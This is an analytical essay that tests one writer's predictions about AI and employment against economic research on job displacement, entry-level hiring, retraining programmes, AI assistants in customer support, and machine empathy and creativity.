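Labor demand here means the total amount employers pay their workers. A machine that displaces workers also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it or have money left for other things, and employers need more people for the tasks that remain. New technology can also give people tasks that nobody did before. The spreadsheet, for example, replaced clerks, made financial calculations cheaper and gave accountants new questions to answer.

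In this account, the net effect on jobs is not necessarily positive. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about what they call "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace workers but don't raise productivity much. An automated telephone menu, for example, may let a company dismiss its operators but save too little money to create much work elsewhere. A machine that raises productivity a lot can be better for workers because it makes the economy much richer.

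They then estimated these effects in the United States. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced labor demand by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%, so the two almost canceled out. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year while the contribution of new tasks fell to 0.35%. The gap of 0.35% a year adds up to roughly 10% over the 30 years. Productivity also grew more slowly, so it offset less of the loss.

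Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the size of both forces from changes in the share of each industry's income that went to workers; they did not count machines or tasks. That share can fall for other reasons, such as companies gaining the power to charge higher prices. A fall in total pay relative to the economy can also mean lower wages instead of fewer jobs.

David Autor and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940, which strongly supports Chen's point about unforeseeable occupations. But they also found that automation had reduced demand for labor more since about 1980, while the jobs added by technologies that help workers had not grown to match. Chen's history of new jobs is mostly right, but the balance between jobs lost and jobs added had been worsening for decades when he gave his talk.

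### Employment since ChatGPT

The clearest sign of trouble since Chen's talks concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, whom Chen had interviewed in 2017, and two Stanford colleagues studied the payroll records of millions of Americans. They compared occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones. After ChatGPT's release, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations.

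AI is not the only possible cause, because technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to rule out these other causes by comparing workers within the same firm, since a firm in trouble should cut back in all occupations, and the gap remained. They also found that the losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, not in those where they mostly use it for help. This is better news for Chen, who hoped people would use AI for help, but it also shows that using it to automate tasks can eliminate jobs.

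Studies of the whole workforce have found much smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no significant change in pay or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations, and their estimates largely ruled out an average effect above about 2%. In 2026, over 90% of managers in an Atlanta Fed survey reported that AI had not affected employment at their firms, according to CryptoNewz's *The AI Jobs Panic Hits a Data Wall*. The same article cites an April paper from the Yale Budget Lab, which found that claims of AI disrupting the labor market were still largely speculative.

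Both sets of findings can be true. Suppose young workers in the most exposed occupations make up 2% of all employees. If 16% of them lost their jobs and nobody else was affected, total employment would fall by only 0.3%, which is easy to miss among ordinary economic fluctuations. Employers who stop hiring beginners keep their existing staff, so a study of people already in work may find no effect. The managers' answers cover what had happened up to the survey, and George concedes in a footnote that expectations, though mostly of no change, lean toward job losses.

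Building data centers has created work for electricians and other skilled trades, which George cites as one reason to think AI has added jobs overall so far. It may have, but these jobs depend on how long the construction boom lasts, and a young programmer who cannot find work isn't trained to do them. Even George, who dismisses the AI job apocalypse as a fantasy, accepts that researchers have found that entry-level jobs highly exposed to AI are becoming harder to get.

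## The skills Chen expected people to need

Chen's third claim was that compassion and creativity would keep their value longest. He based it on a chart from *AI Superpowers* (2018), a book by his friend Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China and now invests in technology companies.

### Kai-Fu Lee's chart

The chart's horizontal axis runs from routine work to work that calls for creativity or strategy, and its vertical axis runs from jobs that need little compassion to jobs that need a great deal. In the TED talk *How AI can save our humanity*, Lee (2018) described how AI would affect each of the four quarters.

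| Quarter of the chart | Example | What Lee expected |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, little compassion | Telemarketer | AI takes over the job |
| Creative or strategic, little compassion | Scientist | AI becomes a tool that makes people more creative |
| Routine, much compassion | Medical caregiver | AI does the analysis and people add the warmth |
| Creative or strategic, much compassion | Psychiatrist | People keep the job and excel at it |

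Chen concluded that machine learning would first displace workers in the quadrant that included telemarketers. He wrote that this left "3 quadrants worth of jobs", which the techniques of the time were "not on a trajectory to displace".

A quarter of the chart need not contain a quarter of the workers, so three quarters of it may not cover most of the labor market. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, an interview about the book, Lee said that most jobs are repetitive, and his examples included truck driving, dishwashing and fruit picking. If half of all workers do routine jobs that need little compassion, the other three quarters of the chart contain the remaining half.

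Lee was also less confident than Chen about those three quarters. According to *Is Your Job AI-Proof?*, a blog post summarizing the book, he called only the psychiatrist's quarter a "Safe Zone". He called the caregiver's quarter "Human Veneer", because AI may do much of the work while a person handles the human contact. He put creative jobs with little human contact in the "Slow Creep", where automation arrives later.

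### Lee's own forecast

Chen used the chart to reassure people, but Lee had drawn it as part of a warning. Lee wrote in Quartz that within 15 years AI would in theory be able to replace 40% to 50% of jobs in the United States, though he thought the actual job losses might come a decade later. In January 2019, a month before Chen's essay appeared, Lee told CBS that automation would replace 40% of the world's jobs (Fortune, 2019).

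Kai-Fu Lee has given different dates for when AI will displace jobs. Ma (2024), in *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*, recalls that Lee once expected AI to replace half of all jobs by about 2027. Lee called that forecast "uncannily accurate" when asked in March 2024 whether he still believed it. AI has improved as fast as he expected, but employment has not fallen by anything close to half.

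Lee also rejected the historical argument behind Chen's second claim. He told IEEE Spectrum that electricity took a century or more to spread, which gave people time to invent new jobs, but that with AI they would have about one generation. He expected some displaced workers to retrain, but feared that many would "learn the wrong job" and lose that one too.

Lee meant the compassionate half of the chart partly as a plan. He wanted society to use the wealth from AI to hire many more social workers and ten times as many teachers, and to pay people for keeping the elderly company or teaching their own children at home. In his essay, Chen writes as if these jobs will simply exist and does not discuss who would pay for them.

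These jobs may not be especially good either. In Lee's future clinic, as in Chen's, AI makes the diagnosis and a person explains it kindly. But Lee thought that person might need only four years of training instead of ten, which would make care cheaper and allow clinics to hire more caregivers. Chen's doctor with the best bedside manner could be competing with people who cost much less to train and employ.

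### What to teach children

Chen says children should first learn empathy, fair play, imagination, how to get along with others and how to say sorry. Practical and technical knowledge should build on that foundation. He takes this lesson from Robert Fulghum, a minister whose *All I Really Need to Know I Learned in Kindergarten* was popular when Chen was growing up.

The labor market had been moving in this direction for decades. In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), the economist David Deming found that between 1980 and 2012, jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US workforce. Jobs that required mathematics but little social interaction shrank by about 3 points. Employment and pay grew most in jobs that needed both skills, which fits Chen's advice to teach both.

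But a child who started kindergarten in 2019 will finish high school in 2032, and Chen gave no reason to think that machines would still be bad at compassion and creativity by then. Children should learn to be fair and kind whether or not employers will pay extra for it.

### Software that trains people at work

Chen does not propose any program for workers who lose their jobs. The closest he comes is describing software that teaches people while they work. Drishti, the startup that films assembly workers, appealed to factories because they lose staff so quickly. Chen writes that even a very well-run American factory might lose 30% of its workers in a year, and that losing 2% in a day is not unusual in China. Cresta's software analyzes how the best salespeople chat with customers and suggests replies for their less experienced colleagues to use.

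Chen also reports that Drishti halved error rates and that new salespeople at Cresta's customers, which included the software company Intuit, needed 66% less time to get up to speed. He does not give the number of workers, the length of time or the basis of comparison, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the software.

A few years later, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) provided better evidence from a study of 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company. During their chats, an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those who didn't have it yet.

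Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved by about 30%, while the best agents gained little speed and their chats got slightly worse. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. That cuts the learning time by about two-thirds, close to Cresta's 66%. The paper does not name the assistant's maker, but its acknowledgments list Zayd Enam and Sebastian Thrun, two of Cresta's founders, so the assistant may be a later version of the product Chen described.

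The agents also seem to have learned from the assistant, since those who had used it still worked faster when it broke down than they had before they got it. This is good evidence for Chen's idea that software can pass on the habits of the best workers.

A newer experiment had more mixed results. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly gave some of Alibaba's customer service agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. These agents had shorter chats and higher customer ratings, but just as many customers came back with the same problem within three days. The weakest agents improved most. The best agents got lower ratings and more repeat complaints, apparently because the assistant disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

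In both studies, the software makes people better at their current job rather than reskilling them for a different one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that a company might respond by hiring more beginners, or by developing AI that replaces its agents altogether. Software that shortens training also makes each worker easier to replace. The job losses among young workers in Brynjolfsson's later payroll study suggest that helping beginners do well does not guarantee companies will hire them.

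The skills Chen discussed with Akella and Daugherty in November 2018 were also mainly for people working alongside machines. Daugherty's book, *Human + Machine*, lists eight "fusion skills" for such workers. One is "intelligent interrogation", knowing how to ask a machine questions that get useful answers. Anyone who uses a chatbot at work now needs this skill, but it does little to help someone who has lost their job.

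### Retraining for a different job

Governments have been retraining displaced workers for decades, with modest results. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017), by Kenneth Fortson and colleagues, describes a large American experiment. Researchers randomly offered some job seekers in 28 parts of the country individual help from an employment counselor, and offered others the same help plus money for training. Two and a half years later, the counseling had raised people's earnings, but there was no clear sign that the training money had raised them further.

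Benjamin Hyman found better results in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), a study of American workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. To get government-funded retraining, they had to apply to an investigator. Some investigators approved many more applications than others, so getting in depended partly on luck, which allowed a fair comparison. Over ten years, workers who got in earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not, but their advantage shrank every year and was gone by the tenth. The skills in demand when they retrained had presumably become less valuable, much as Lee feared.

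Hyman and three other economists then wrote *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), which uses records of 1.6 million spells in federal job training programs between 2012 and 2023. The economists compared people who trained with similar people who only got help looking for work. Training raised the earnings of workers from highly exposed occupations substantially, though by about 25% less than it did for those from less exposed ones. Those who trained for jobs that make heavy use of AI gained 29% less than those who chose more general training.

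This is encouraging for Chen because it shows that exposed workers can learn other work, and that a general education may help them more than a course in the latest technology. But nearly all of these people trained before ChatGPT existed. They had lost their jobs for the usual reasons, and most could move into office work that AI had not yet affected.

### What GPT-3 changed

Chen returned to skills in the July 2020 podcast about GPT-3 (Chen and Chokshi). Chokshi read out a prediction by Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, that within 10 to 20 years many people would work by describing what they wanted, letting AI build it and debugging the result. Chen picked out two new tasks from this: choosing good examples to show the AI at the start and finding its mistakes. He said only AI researchers got paid to do either at the time, but both could be "mainstream knowledge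 work in 10 years".

This prediction came true early, and many programmers now work roughly as Buterin described. Chokshi suggested that the change would open technical work to people who describe things well but never learned to program, and Chen agreed.

Chen's general view of jobs had not changed, but the skills he now recommended were technical, and he didn't mention compassion or Lee's chart. GPT-3 raised doubts about both of the chart's axes. Chokshi had opened the episode by listing poems, screenplays and advice for chief executives that GPT-3 had written. Chen suggested that startups might use such a model to build "a mental health app that talks to you", which is close to the crisis counselor's job he had praised at the end of his essay.

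He also said that GPT-3 might be the start of a path to general intelligence, since it could do tasks nobody had designed it for, such as adding two-digit numbers. He stressed that it was much too early to tell. He did not connect this possibility to what children ought to learn, but it should have made him less sure about that, because the chart is based on the assumption that machines will stay narrow.

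### Compassion

Researchers have since compared the empathy of people and machines in writing. John Ayers and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 195 medical questions that doctors had already answered on a public internet forum. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), they report that health professionals who did not know who wrote each answer rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with under 5% of the doctors'. ChatGPT's answers were about four times as long, and the doctors were volunteers writing in their spare time.

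Later studies have mostly had similar results. Alastair Howcroft and colleagues combined the results of 13 such comparisons in *AI Chatbots Versus Human Healthcare Professionals* (2025) and found that AI scored about two points higher on a ten-point scale of empathy. Nearly all the comparisons used written exchanges, and the raters were often not the patients, so they are little guide to how a nurse does at a bedside. But they do show that machines can write kind and attentive messages, which Lee's chart treats as something only people can do.

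But people still care who is being kind to them. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin and colleagues, describes nine experiments with more than 6,000 people. Participants felt better about a supportive message if they believed a person had written it, even when AI had written all the messages. They also valued a person's message less if they suspected AI had helped.

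The last finding is awkward for Chen, who wanted software to make people more humane at work. An Intuit salesperson he quotes had worried that Cresta would get in the way of a personal conversation but found that it helped. The customers might have felt differently if they had known that Cresta suggested some of the friendly lines.

Lee now defends compassionate jobs mainly by arguing that people won't accept machines in them. Ma reports that Lee said in 2024 that AI can fake compassion, but that people would not accept the fake for at least 50 years. This is more plausible than arguing that machines can't fake compassion, and Rubin's results support it. But people's reluctance protects jobs only where the person receiving the care gets to choose. An insurer may prefer a chatbot that costs almost nothing, and someone who can't afford a counselor may be glad to have a chatbot.

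### Creativity

In his TED talk, Lee said that creative jobs were safe because "AI can optimize but not create". AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows how hard it is to separate the two. A language model suggests changes to a computer program, another program scores the results, and the system keeps the best versions and tries again. Although this process is optimization, it produced a new way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, when the best method known since 1969 had needed 49. People still had to choose the problem and decide how to score the answers, though AI has since done much harder mathematics.

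Machines also do well at creative work that has no right answer. For *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked over 1,600 people to tell poems by famous poets from imitations by ChatGPT. Participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and tended to like the imitations better. Few of them read much poetry, and an expert might have chosen differently. But most people who pay for writing aren't experts either, and they want a product description or a newsletter.

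In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on a large online marketplace. In the months after ChatGPT's release, those in the most affected kinds of work, such as writing and editing, got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than those in less affected work. Among the affected freelancers, those with the best records fared no better than the rest. The losses were small, but Chen's reading of the chart implied that writers would be among the last to have any.

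Lee still believes in human creativity. In Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026), he says that AI has no "right brain" and could never have come up with the iPhone, reusable rockets or ChatGPT by itself. Nobody has tested this claim, and very few people could have come up with those inventions either, so the claim is not much help to someone choosing a career.

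His advice for everyone else has changed more. He still recommends work that depends on trust, such as nursing and teaching, but now also recommends physical work in unpredictable places, such as plumbing or repairing air conditioners, because robots lag far behind other kinds of AI. His book had a separate chart for physical jobs, with dexterity as one axis. Chen used only the chart of creativity and compassion, which doesn't measure dexterity and so would put an air conditioner repairer not far from a telemarketer.
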